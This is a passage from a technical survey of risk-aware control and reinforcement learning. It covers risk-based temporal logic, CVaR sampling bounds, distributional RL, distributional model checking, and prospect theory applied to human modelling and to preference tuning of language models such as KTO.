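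To find a controller, the method replaces each random position with its mean and adds a safety margin. Any trajectory that satisfies the resulting ordinary STL formula also satisfies the RiSTL formula. For the earlier wall with a Gaussian error of 0.2 m, a nonnegative CVaR at 1% requires a margin of 0.53 m. A chance constraint requires 0.47 m at 99% and the same 0.53 m at about 99.6%. With Gaussian errors and straight boundaries, requiring a nonnegative CVaR is therefore equivalent to a stricter chance constraint.

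In a simulation with CVaR at 10%, a robot has to visit two regions while avoiding a wall and a square obstacle. The paper describes the passage between the wall and the obstacle as too risky, but the passage is closed only because the paper uses a margin of 0.85. Under the paper's own definitions, the risk limit requires a margin of only 0.56, which would leave a gap of 0.39.

Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020), in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, also apply risk measures to predicates, but they assume only the mean and variance of the disturbances. Their distributionally robust VaR is the worst case over all distributions with that mean and variance. For straight boundaries and a permitted risk of δ, the margin is √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, the same bound that gave 1.99 m for the wall at 99%. This margin also keeps the CVaR nonnegative for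 every such distribution, because in the worst case the whole tail lies at a single point. As in RiSTL, the guarantee holds only for individual predicates at individual time steps.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated vehicles subject to heavy-tailed disturbances. The vehicles had to avoid an obstacle and stay close together while one of them reached a goal. That vehicle reached the goal in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 16 of 100 for a controller that ignored the disturbances. This controller is a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show what the method adds over Gaussian margins. The researchers also stopped the margins from growing after the first second of each plan, so the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the plan.

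*Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to every moment in continuous time for linear systems. In 10,000 simulated runs, a robot travelling repeatedly between two goals never hit an obstacle. It left the permitted area in 0.3% of runs, although the constraint on each boundary allowed a 40% risk. As with the chance-constrained planners, most of the allowed risk went unused.

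### The risk of the whole formula

Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues instead compute one robustness value per run and apply the risk measure to its distribution. This is a whole-run objective, so it covers the risk of ever hitting an obstacle. The method needs no model, only independent runs from the same distribution, and it evaluates existing controllers without designing new ones. (They work with negated robustness. The figures below have the sign reversed, so higher is better.)

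With N runs and confidence 1 − δ, the observed fraction of runs below any threshold is off by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

With 15,000 runs and 99% confidence, the margin of error is 1.3 percentage points, so the 3.7% quantile of the sample is a safe lower bound for the VaR at 5%.

They applied this to six routes for a delivery robot among obstacles with uncertain positions. Three of the routes had a robustness of about 0.25 or more in 90% of runs. At 97.5%, their guaranteed robustness was 0.09, 0.08 and 0.25, so the third was the best.

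For CVaR, the method also requires robustness to lie between known limits a and b. The lower bound is the CVaR of the sample at level α minus

(b − a) · √(5 · ln(3/δ) / (N · α))

The researchers clip extreme values to obtain these limits. They argue that this is harmless because a run at the lower limit already violates the formula. But clipping removes the difference between a bad violation and a catastrophic one, which CVaR is used to capture.

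### Lane keeping in simulation

Lindemann and colleagues trained four neural networks to steer a car through a double left turn in the driving simulator CARLA, then ran each 1,000 times with random starting positions and steering noise. Two of the networks received only part of the car's state or a camera-based estimate, and both did poorly. Of the other two, one imitated an expert controller. The other used a learned barrier function, which is meant to keep the car within a set of safe states. The table gives lower bounds for the mean and VaR at 99% confidence:

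| Requirement | Runs satisfied, imitation / barrier | Mean, imitation / barrier | VaR at 5%, imitation / barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always within 2.25 m of the path | 97.5% / 86.3% | 0.25 / 0.38 | −0.46 / −1.13 |
| The same, after the first 10 s | 97.5% / 100% | 0.25 / 0.81 | −0.46 / 0.79 |
| Settles within 1.25 m early on | 100% / 99.8% | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.32 / −0.06 |
| Recovers quickly from later errors | 70.3% / 97.4% | −0.13 / −0.13 | −0.25 / −0.06 |
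| Turns back towards the path | 100% / 100% | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.13 / 0.32 |

On the first requirement, the barrier controller has the better mean, but the imitation controller has the better VaR. The imitation controller also satisfies the requirement in a larger share of runs, so an engineer could see the problem without a tail risk measure. The last row is a better argument for using such a measure, because both controllers succeeded in every run. But their order in that row depends on the VaR level, with the barrier controller having the higher VaR at 5% and the imitation controller at 10% and 15%.

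The VaR figures at 5% can't come from the stated formula, because with 1,000 runs the possible error is 5.1 percentage points, which is more than 5% and leaves no quantile to use. The published values appear to be the worst observed runs, or close to them. They are still valid but loose lower bounds. The imitation controller satisfied the first requirement in 975 of 1,000 runs. An exact binomial calculation from that count gives 99% confidence that it satisfies the requirement at least about 96% of the time, and therefore that its VaR at 5% is at least zero.

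The CVaR bounds are too loose to use. For the imitation controller, the bound at 15% is −1.44, which is below the clipping limit of −1.25. Without the error term of 1.53, the sample estimates are 0.09 for the imitation controller and −0.29 for the barrier controller. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would take about 233,000 runs. The researchers left CVaR out of their remaining comparisons.

### Metres, radians and harm

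Robustness depends on the choice of units, unlike the probability of violation. Suppose a formula limits both a robot's distance from a wall and its speed. One controller comes 0.1 m too close in its worst 5% of runs, and another drives 0.3 m/s too fast in its worst 5%. Their CVaRs are −0.1 and −0.3, so the first looks better. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, the CVaRs are −10 and −0.3, and the second looks better. The last requirement in the CARLA test has this problem because it combines a distance in metres with an angle in radians.

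Rescaling can change the sign of the CVaR but not that of the VaR, which depends only on how often the formula fails. Counting violations double, for example, lowers controller A's CVaR at the ledge from 0.004 to −0.012, below a required minimum of zero. Distance is also a poor measure of harm, since a robot 10 cm beyond the ledge falls just as far as one 30 cm beyond it.

Lindemann and colleagues let the designer convert robustness into a cost with any increasing function, and their result about erring on the safe side still holds. The designer then has to choose the function, which poses the same difficulty as choosing a penalty for a fall.

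Robustness has a practical advantage over a satisfaction probability because it can be used to bound a real system's risk from simulations. If the simulated VaR at 5% is 0.10 m and the real robot's robustness is never more than 0.05 m below the simulated value, the real VaR is at least 0.05 m. The same subtraction works for CVaR. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses this idea to bound the risk of a disturbed system from runs of an undisturbed one, with an underwater vehicle and a small racing car as examples. A satisfaction probability alone gives no such bound, since a small disturbance could turn every narrow success into a failure.

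### Verification by repeated trials

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of tail risk measures, describes a simpler test that runs the system N times and records the lowest robustness. Each run has probability α of falling in the worst fraction α of outcomes, so all N runs miss it with probability (1 − α)^N. The lowest observed value is therefore a lower bound for the VaR at level α with confidence 1 − (1 − α)^N.

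In one of their case studies, a four-legged robot moved among four randomly placed obstacles for 15 seconds per run. It stayed safe in all 50 runs, which shows with 99.5% confidence that it is safe in at least 90% of such runs. In another, the researchers used 300 runs each for a four-legged robot and a group of wheeled robots to bound the VaR at 1%, and 20,000 further runs confirmed the bounds. Because each run draws a new layout, such a result describes the average over layouts, and a controller that always fails in a particular rare layout could pass.

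Stricter requirements take many more runs. Akella and colleagues cite industrial targets for the probability of failure that range from one in ten thousand to one in a billion. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets these targets would take between 30,000 and 3 billion runs without a violation.

The lowest observed robustness bounds the CVaR only if the engineer also knows how low a run's robustness can go. Suppose the lowest robustness in 300 runs is 0.05 and no run can go below −1. With about 95% confidence, at most 1% of runs are below 0.05, so the CVaR at 5% is at least (0.01 · (−1) + 0.04 · 0.05) / 0.05 = −0.16. Most of that figure comes from the assumed limit of −1, which the engineer can't confirm from the runs.

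### Conformal bounds and learned controllers

Conformal prediction can bound robustness as well as detector errors. It needs fewer runs than the tests above but gives a weaker guarantee. With 99 recorded runs, the next run's robustness is at least the fifth lowest recorded value with probability 95%. This probability averages over the recorded data as well as the next run. *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which combines conformal prediction with CVaR for groups of agents under shared STL tasks, notes that the probability for a particular set of recordings, called its coverage, follows a beta distribution. In this example, about one set of 99 runs in twenty has coverage below 91%.

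Robustness can also guide the training of a controller. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses a smooth version of robustness so that a learning algorithm can follow its gradient. This version is positive exactly when a run satisfies the formula. The method excludes "or", "until" and nested temporal operators, so it could not handle the recovery requirement in the CARLA test.

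All the sampling bounds above assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) addresses changing conditions by combining STL robustness with adaptive conformal prediction, which widens its margin after each wrong prediction and narrows it slightly after each correct one. The long-run error rate approaches the chosen level even if conditions change, but errors can cluster just after a change, before the margin has widened enough.

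## Learning and verifying whole distributions of return

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of the return for every state and action while the agent is still learning, whereas repeated trials measure how a finished controller performs from its starting point. The agent can calculate a mean, a CVaR or a CPT-value from each distribution, but choosing actions by one of these values does not always optimise it.

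### An equation between distributions

Under a fixed policy, the return from a state is the next reward plus the return from the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation takes the mean of both sides, but the distributions match too:

Z(s, a) ≅ R + γ · Z(S′, A′)

Here Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and ≅ means "has the same distribution as". When the robot always tries the ledge, its wheels spin with probability 0.5, and the return from then on has the same distribution as Z. Otherwise the return is 9 (probability 0.495) or −100 (probability 0.005). Solving for Z gives a return of 9 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01.

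Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proved in 2017 that applying the distributional Bellman equation repeatedly converges to the true distribution of return if the policy is fixed. If the agent also switches to the action with the highest mean as it learns, the means still converge but the distributions may not, because actions with equal means can have different spreads.

A computer needs a finite description of each distribution. The 2017 algorithm, C51, learns probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns. Its successor, QR-DQN, learns N returns and gives each a fixed probability of 1/N. The i-th is trained to estimate the quantile at level (2i − 1)/(2N).

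The learning rule is quantile regression. Each target above an estimate pushes it up with force τ, the estimate's level, and each target below pushes it down with force 1 − τ. Suppose an agent earns 1 and lands in a state with the estimates 0, 2, 6 and 10. Without discounting, the targets are 1, 3, 7 and 11. With a step size of 1, the estimates for the previous state change as follows:

| Level | Estimate | Targets below it | Change |
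|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0 | 0 of 4 | +0.125 |
| 37.5% | 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.125 |
| 62.5% | 5 | 2 of 4 | +0.125 |
| 87.5% | 8 | 3 of 4 | +0.125 |

Each estimate changes by its quantile level minus the fraction of targets below it. QR-DQN makes the change smaller for small errors, but with a threshold of 1 that makes no difference here. The size of a large error has no effect. If the lowest target were −100 instead of 1, the lowest estimate would fall by 0.125 and would need 800 such updates to get from 0 to −100.

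Representing rare events also takes many estimates. With fewer than 50, every estimate for the ledge settles at 9, so the learned distribution leaves out the fall. With 60, the lowest estimate settles at −100 and has a weight of 1.7%, so the CVaR at 5% is −27.3 instead of the true −12.8. With 200, the two lowest estimates together have exactly the right weight, 1%.

### Implicit quantile networks and the CPT curve

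*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed the fixed list of levels. Its network (IQN) takes a level τ as an extra input and returns the corresponding quantile. To evaluate an action, the agent draws random levels between 0 and 1, passes each through a function β and averages the quantiles at the resulting levels. This average estimates the mean return if β leaves the levels unchanged, or the CVaR over the worst 5% of returns if β(τ) = 0.05τ.

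Among other functions, Dabney and colleagues tried the CPT weighting curve, with an exponent of 0.71 from a study of human choices but without a reference point or loss aversion. They applied the curve in the wrong direction, because sampling with CPT's weights requires its inverse. CPT's curve turns a cumulative probability of 1% into a weight of 3.6%, but when the agent passes random levels through the same curve, only 0.16% of them land in the worst 1% of returns. CPT increases the impact of the tails, and Dabney and colleagues observe that their setting reduces it.

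The difference can reverse a decision. The corridor is worth 7, and the ledge has a mean of 7.91. With linear values, the ledge scores 8.83 under their sampling rule but 5.03 if the curve acts on the cumulative probability of a bad outcome. The "CPT" agent would therefore prefer the ledge by a wider margin than an agent that maximises the mean, while the correct weighting favours the corridor.

Dabney and colleagues compared these functions on six Atari games. The CPT curve gave almost the same scores as the mean. Two risk-averse settings did much better than the mean on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious of them, CVaR at 10%, did somewhat worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking setting did clearly worse than the mean on three games. These are all average scores, so they don't show whether any agent improved the tail it was supposed to optimise. Dabney and colleagues suggest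 that caution may keep a player alive longer, which earns points in many games.

On the full set of 57 games, IQN chose actions using only the mean return. Its median score was 218% of the human score, compared with 193% for QR-DQN and 79% for DQN, the standard method without distributions. These results showed that distributional learning can raise average scores, but they did not test whether it can control risk.

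Later work improved the estimates. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists networks that prevent quantiles from crossing, so that the 20% quantile never exceeds the 30% one. It also lists a 2025 method that learns quantiles together with expectiles, a related family of statistics. A better estimate does not determine how the agent should act on it.

### Choosing the best tail at every step

In each state, an IQN agent set to use CVaR picks the action with the highest CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that this rule can lead to neither the best whole-run policy nor the best step-by-step policy.

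A probe that has two chances to send a signal worth 1 illustrates their counterexamples. Each attempt fails with probability 0.3. If the first attempt fails, the probe can try again or send a short backup message worth 0.1, which always gets through. The goal is to maximize CVaR at 20%.

If the probe tries again after a failure, it ends with nothing in 9% of runs, so the CVaR over whole runs is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55. If it sends the backup instead, the CVaR is 0.1, so a second attempt is better under the whole-run objective. But once the first attempt has failed, a second attempt considered on its own has a CVaR of 0, because it fails more than 20% of the time. An agent that recalculates at that point, as the trader did halfway, therefore sends the backup.

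Now suppose the probe must choose at the start between sending the backup and making up to two attempts at the signal. Under the step-by-step objective, the second attempt is worth 0, which makes the first worth 0 as well, so the probe should send the backup. The distributional agent calculates a value of 0.55 from the full distribution for both attempts, so it tries the signal. It followed the step-by-step objective in one version of the problem and the whole-run objective in the other.

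Lim and Malik's remedy is to remember a threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott do, and use the learned distributions to find the action with the smallest mean shortfall. The probe starts with a threshold of 1, the 20% quantile of the best plan. After a failure, trying again has a mean shortfall of 0.3 and the backup has 0.9, so the probe tries again. (Tracking a risk level instead would bring back the inconsistency that Godbout and Durand found in CVaR decompositions.)

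The method stores only one distribution per state and action, although the right distribution can depend on the threshold. The proofs therefore assume a unique best policy that does not depend on the past. Even under this assumption, Lim and Malik show only that the correct distributions are a fixed point of their update, not that learning reaches them. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises this gap and offers an alternative with a convergence result that also covers other risk measures. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) identifies a difficulty with Bäuerle and Ott's construction, which gives the learner sparse rewards because the shortfall is known only when the run ends.

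### What dynamic programming can optimise

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade derive two conditions that an objective has to meet for dynamic programming to work in every MDP:

1. Independence: if one lottery scores higher than another, mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse the order.
2. Translation: adding the same amount to every outcome does not reverse the order.

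For a finite number of steps without discounting, they prove that the only continuous objectives that qualify are the mean and exponential utility, or scores that rank policies the same way. Ordinary dynamic programming already handles these objectives, so keeping whole distributions adds no new ones.

CPT fails both conditions. It fails translation because adding 5 euros to every outcome reversed the choice of the bettor with one coupon. It also fails independence, as a choice between a certain 30 and an 80% chance of 45 shows. With the standard parameters, the CPT-values are 19.9 and 17.3, so the certain 30 ranks higher. But if the agent has only a 25% chance of reaching this choice and otherwise gets nothing, a plan to take the certain 30 has a CPT-value of 5.8, and a plan to gamble has 7.4. Backward calculation still picks the certain 30 because it ranks higher in the later state, although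 the best plan from the start is to gamble.

If the state includes the reward accumulated so far, the objective no longer has to rank returns the same way after a constant is added to all of them. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows that the objective must still be indifferent to mixtures, meaning that if one policy scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it must also do so when the starting point is random. Discounting all returns must also leave their ranking unchanged. If an objective violates either condition, a greedy choice can be wrong even when the agent knows the optimal return distributions.

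The choice between 30 and 45 violates the mixture condition, so CPT with probability weighting still fails. Without weighting, CPT is an expected utility, and every expected utility meets the condition. Discounting is no obstacle if the running total starts at minus the reference point, because multiplying a gain or loss by γ multiplies its standard subjective value by γ^0.88. For a finite number of steps without discounting, the position is:

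| Objective | Original states | With accumulated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes |
| CPT value function, undistorted probabilities | No | Yes |
| CVaR | No | Yes, with a search over thresholds |
| CPT with probability weighting | No | No |

CVaR itself violates the mixture condition and qualifies only through the threshold formula. CPT policy gradients avoid the problem by working with complete runs.

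When runs have no time limit, an agent can choose an optimal action at every step and still fail to maximise its objective. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the probability that its discounted return is above zero, and at each step it can either collect 1 and stop or wait. Waiting one more step does not lower this probability, since the agent can still collect a positive amount later, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never collects anything. Ávila Pires and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that small changes in the returns cause at most proportionally small changes in the score. CPT's standard value function does not meet this requirement, because its slope is infinite at the reference point. It is not known whether the requirement is necessary.

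They also built a learning agent, DηN, by combining QR-DQN with the running total. In Pong, they could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores by changing the starting total.

Evaluating a fixed policy is possible for many more objectives, but the approximation error builds up. With N quantiles, H steps and rewards in a range of width D, Marthe and colleagues bound the error of a distorted mean by

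L · H² · D / (2N)

where L is the steepest slope of the weighting function. For CVaR at 10%, L is 10. With 1,000 quantiles and 70 steps that each pay 0 or 1, the bound is 24.5, on returns between 0 and 70. In their experiment the errors did grow with the square of the number of steps, but they were several times smaller than the bound. For the standard CPT curves, L is infinite and the formula gives no bound at all.

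### Constraining the tail of the cost

A critic is the part of a learning agent that estimates the outcomes of an action. Many safe learning methods train a second critic for costs such as collisions and keep the mean cost below a limit. If this critic estimates the distribution of the cost, the limit can apply to the CVaR instead. Akella and colleagues note that such a limit also enforces a chance constraint.

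The agent usually trades reward against safety through a multiplier, a penalty rate that rises while the estimated CVaR is above the limit and falls while it is below. The same problem arises here as with the probe. If a robot with a cost limit of 10 has already incurred 8, a critic that estimates only future cost will rate an action with a tail cost of 6 as within the limit, although the total would be 14. The state therefore has to include the cost so far. Ávila Pires and colleagues list constraint satisfaction as a use of their method, and their running total can have several components, so it can track reward and cost separately.

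*Beyond CVaR* (2025) learns policies that optimize spectral risk measures over the whole run. These measures generalize CVaR by taking a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The paper also cites a 2024 method that uses such measures as constraints. But *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* finds that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR still search only among policies that ignore the past, and these policies are not enough to optimize CVaR over the whole run.

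Like the CVaR gradient on the ledge, the multiplier does not react to a danger that never occurred in training.

### Computing distributions from a model

Verification avoids this weakness when a complete model is available. *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking* (Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, 2023) extends the model checker PRISM to compute the distribution of the total cost a run accumulates until it satisfies a temporal-logic formula. For example, a user can compute the variance of the energy a robot uses until it has visited one location and then another. A run must be able to satisfy the formula in finitely many steps.

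For a Markov chain, the algorithm works forwards:

1. Find the states from which a run can never reach the target, and assign those runs an infinite cost.
2. List every combination of current state and cost so far, with its probability.
3. Advance all the combinations by one step.
4. Repeat until the runs that are still undecided have a total probability of at most ε.

Each computed probability is then within ε of the true one. (The paper states that the computed probabilities are never too low, but this can't be true for costs that the calculation has not reached yet.) In the earlier process that ends with probability 0.5 at each step, an ε of 0.001 requires ten steps. The computed mean is 1.998 instead of 2, and the CVaR at 5% is 6.21 instead of 6.25. The error in the CVaR can be much larger in other models, because ε limits the probability of the undecided runs but not their final costs.

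For an MDP, the algorithm stores an approximate distribution for each state and applies the distributional Bellman equation until the changes are small. To minimise the mean, it picks the action with the lowest mean cost. To minimise CVaR, it adds Bäuerle and Ott's threshold to the state, rounded to one of n evenly spaced values. The loss from rounding is at most proportional to the spacing, but the model becomes n times as large. Once the algorithm has chosen a policy, the forward method can compute that policy's distribution to precision ε. This checks the policy's risk but doesn't show whether a better policy exists.

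Elsayed-Aly and colleagues tested both versions on five problems. All the figures are costs, so lower is better:

| Problem | Minimising the mean: mean / CVaR | Minimising CVaR: mean / CVaR | Time for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 61.9 / 98.0 | 85.3 / 92.2 | 36 s |
| Deep-sea treasure | 359.3 / 474.6 | 370.1 / 458.6 | 72 s |
| Obstacles | 402.7 / 479.2 | 402.9 / 478.4 | 4.2 h |
| Drone mission | 123.8 / 168.8 | 134.9 / 169.1 | 39 min |
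| Robot with battery | 184.0 / 382.0 | 184.6 / 380.9 | 2.6 h |

The first two problems show a clear trade-off. In the betting game, the cost is 100 minus the player's final money, so the cautious policy, which minimises CVaR, keeps an average of 7.8 units in the worst runs instead of 2.0, but its mean winnings are 23.4 units lower. On the drone mission, the cautious policy improves CVaR by 0.5 and makes the average mission about 11 time units longer. This comparison uses the forward method's CVaR of 169.6 for the other policy, because an approximation error makes the cautious policy's CVaR look worse than the other's. For the obstacles and the battery, the two CVaRs differ by less than the approximation errors, so the table does not establish that the hours of extra computation produced a safer policy.

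The forward method is often fast. On one communication protocol with 9.6 million states, it took a second, compared with 72 minutes for the distributional Bellman equation, which computes a distribution for every state. On a model with a wide range of possible costs, the forward method was slower, taking 39 minutes compared with 21 for the Bellman equation.

The CPT-value of a fixed policy is also easy to find from the computed distribution, by sorting the outcomes and applying the weights. But the steep ends of the weighting curves magnify the error. If the undecided runs have a probability of 0.001 and turn out to have the worst losses, CPT gives them a weight of 0.008.

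Elsayed-Aly and colleagues assume whole-number costs. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) handles continuous costs by approximating their distribution with a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe sums of random waiting times. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) estimates quantiles and CVaR from simulated runs, so it can handle models too large to enumerate. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the whole estimated cumulative distribution at once. By this bound, about 2.6 million runs are enough to estimate every cumulative probability to within 0.001 with 99% confidence, however many states the model has.

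## Prospect theory as a model of people and as a training objective for language models

An engineer can use CPT to predict people's choices or to set a machine's objective. The model of a ride-sharing passenger in the 2018 verification study is an example of the first use, and the traffic lights that maximised drivers' CPT-value are an example of the second. Evidence that CPT accurately predicts people's choices supports only the first use.

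### How well it predicts people

In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from the original 1979 paper on prospect theory. They replicated 94% of the results, though some effects were weaker than in the original and their strength differed between countries.

The parameters are less stable. A 2024 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of the loss-aversion factor and found a mean of 1.96, below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* lists several studies in which the estimate depends on the gambles offered. In one, Walasek and Stewart (2015) asked people to accept or reject gambles with even odds. People looked loss-averse when the possible gains covered a wider range than the possible losses, and the effect reversed when the losses covered the wider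 range. CPT's prediction for the choice between the two coupon bets depends on the loss-aversion factor, so it can change with how an experimenter measures that factor.

With enough data, more flexible models do better. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Peterson and colleagues collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and used machine learning to fit a range of decision theories to them. They found that a model whose value and weighting functions change with the pair of gambles was more accurate than the existing theories. CPT, which uses the same curves for every choice, is a good approximation.

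### Simulated people against reward maximisers

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* pairs simulated people with reward maximisers in seven two-player games. The "AI" learns by Q-learning and picks the action with the highest estimated reward. The "learning human" also learns from rewards but chooses using the CPT formula with standard parameters. The "aware human" knows the payoffs and assumes its opponent will respond optimally to whatever it does. Each pair plays 50,000 rounds, either without memory or remembering the last two rounds. The reference point is a running average of the player's own rewards, a running average of the opponent's, or the value the player expects from the game.

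Neither side had a clear overall advantage. In repeated matching pennies, where the best plan is to choose each side of the coin half the time, some learning humans chose one side 90% of the time, yet the players' rewards stayed about even. In a game where cooperation gives each player 3 and playing safe gives 1, two AIs without memory settled on playing safe, while most other pairs cooperated.

The learning human did worst in a game where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Against other learners, it let the other player have their preferred outcome, but in about 10% of rounds it still played its own favourite and got nothing. The paper attributes this to diminishing sensitivity, which shrinks the difference in value between two actions when both are far above the reference point. But the better action still has the higher value, and the smaller difference matters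 mainly because the program chooses at random whenever two actions' values are within 0.1 of each other. The result may therefore be a product of that rule.

The results for the aware human don't test prospect theory. The aware human treats its opponent's reply as certain, so there are no probabilities to distort, and a value function never changes which of two certain payoffs is higher. Apart from near-ties, a reward-maximising agent that reasoned the same way would make the same choices. When two aware humans play chicken, each expects the other to swerve, so they crash every time and lose 10 each.

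The paper also misinterprets a game that is supposed to have no equilibrium under CPT. With the printed payoffs, the second player always does better with its second action, and the first player's best reply is its first action, so the game has an ordinary equilibrium in fixed actions. All the players settled on fixed actions, which the paper treats as confirmation that there is no equilibrium.

*Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* studies markets in which every player follows CPT and competes for partners, as customers compete for drivers. The players try the partners in turn and estimate each one's CPT-value from the sorted rewards. Once the rankings are clear, they propose to their favourites, and anyone who is rejected moves on to the next choice. The result is a stable matching, in which no player and partner both prefer each other to their current matches.

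Probability weighting can change which partners players are matched with. Suppose one partner gives a reward 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. A player who maximises expected reward prefers the first only if its reward is more than 9 times as large, but for a CPT player with the standard weighting function, 3.8 times is enough. Learning the rankings also takes longer. When the smallest difference between partners halves, the paper's bound on the losses from exploration grows by a factor of 9.7, the same factor as in the general guarantee for estimating a CPT-value. An improved algorithm that drops poor partners early reduces the factor to about 5 in markets with far more partners than players.

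The paper's opening example does not fit its model. Most people would rather save 200 lives for certain than take a 35% chance of saving 600, and the paper attributes this to the weighting function. But with the standard weighting function and the paper's linear utility, the gamble scores 207 and the certain option 200, so players in the model would gamble. A curved value function would make the certain option score higher.

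### Training on good and bad answers

Developers tune language models on human feedback after initial training on text. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which answer in each pair people preferred. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only single answers labelled good or bad.

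For an answer y to a prompt x, let

r = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before the training began. The value of the answer is

λ_D · σ(β · (r − z₀)) if the label is good

λ_U · σ(β · (z₀ − r)) if the label is bad

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model itself would give. Training maximises the average value over the labelled examples.

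Suppose β is 0.1 and a good answer has become 20 times as likely as before, so r is 3. If z₀ is 0, the value is 0.574. If the model has drifted so far that z₀ is also 3, the value is 0.5, the same as at the start. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes good answers. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

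| Part of CPT | In KTO |
|---|---|
| Reference point | Kept, but it moves as the model changes |
| Diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses | Kept, with a logistic curve in place of the power 0.88 |
| Loss aversion | Off by default (λ_D = λ_U = 1) |
| Probability weighting | Dropped |

Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting because people don't see the full distribution of a model's answers. The outcomes also differ from those in CPT. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects chose between sums of money, whereas r is a change in log-probability that readers don't see. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

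The two λ factors mainly correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. When they gave bad examples twice the weight of good ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's factor, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5. They suggest extra weight on bad examples might still suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

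The shape of the curve mattered too. Replacing it with a straight line reduced the same reasoning score to 6.1, and a curve that was concave everywhere gave 43.2. The logistic curve is nearly flat far from z₀, so examples there have little effect on training, which could explain these results without reference to human attitudes to risk. At β = 0.1, the gradient with respect to r is about 38 times smaller for an example 50 units from z₀ than for one at z₀. This protects the model from wrong labels, as the paper points out, but it also makes the model slow to unlearn a bad answer it strongly favours.

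In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one set of school maths problems, it scored 53.5%, against 40.0% for DPO. Later comparisons are less favourable. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of several sizes on the same kind of maths problems. KTO scored 51.2% against DPO's 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but 80.2% against 83.9% at 7 billion. In a larger test at 1.5 billion parameters, none of the 19 alternatives to DPO was significantly better than it.

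*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) also found that no method beat DPO after careful tuning. The most important difference between methods was whether they compared two answers or scored each one separately. The paper did not test KTO under that name, but it tested APO-Zero, which is equivalent to KTO with z₀ fixed at 0 and equal weights.

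Both comparisons used paired data, so they did not test KTO where it has a practical advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, especially when one kind of rating is much more common or the labels are noisy. These reasons concern the data and would apply even if KTO had no connection with prospect theory. *GAW-PO* (2026) used KTO as a baseline with both weights still at 1.

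Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, try to restore probability weighting. They assume that people distort the probabilities of text the same way they distort the probabilities of monetary gambles, and they derive a rule for ignoring some words in the training data. The version they use in practice makes two changes to a method such as KTO or DPO. It regularly replaces the frozen copy with a recent version of the model, and it limits the ratio π/π₀ for each word to between 0.22 and 4.48.

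With these changes, models trained on a fixed set of answers matched models trained on fresh answers of their own. The models trained on fresh answers had won 1.3 to 1.6 times as many comparisons as models trained on the fixed set without the changes. Most of the gain came from updating the frozen copy. The limits on the ratio were necessary to close the rest of the gap, but Liu and colleagues chose the limits that worked best rather than deriving them from measurements of how people perceive probability. The same limits also worked for maths problems with a single correct answer. The experiments therefore support the two changes more than the theory behind them.

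### Loss aversion from a nearby catastrophe

The reflection effect can appear without a CPT objective, as it did for the agent near a catastrophic state. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* also derives a formula for that agent's loss aversion. The agent's state is its distance from the catastrophe, and at each step it can choose a move with a known outcome or a gamble that takes it closer to the catastrophe or farther away.

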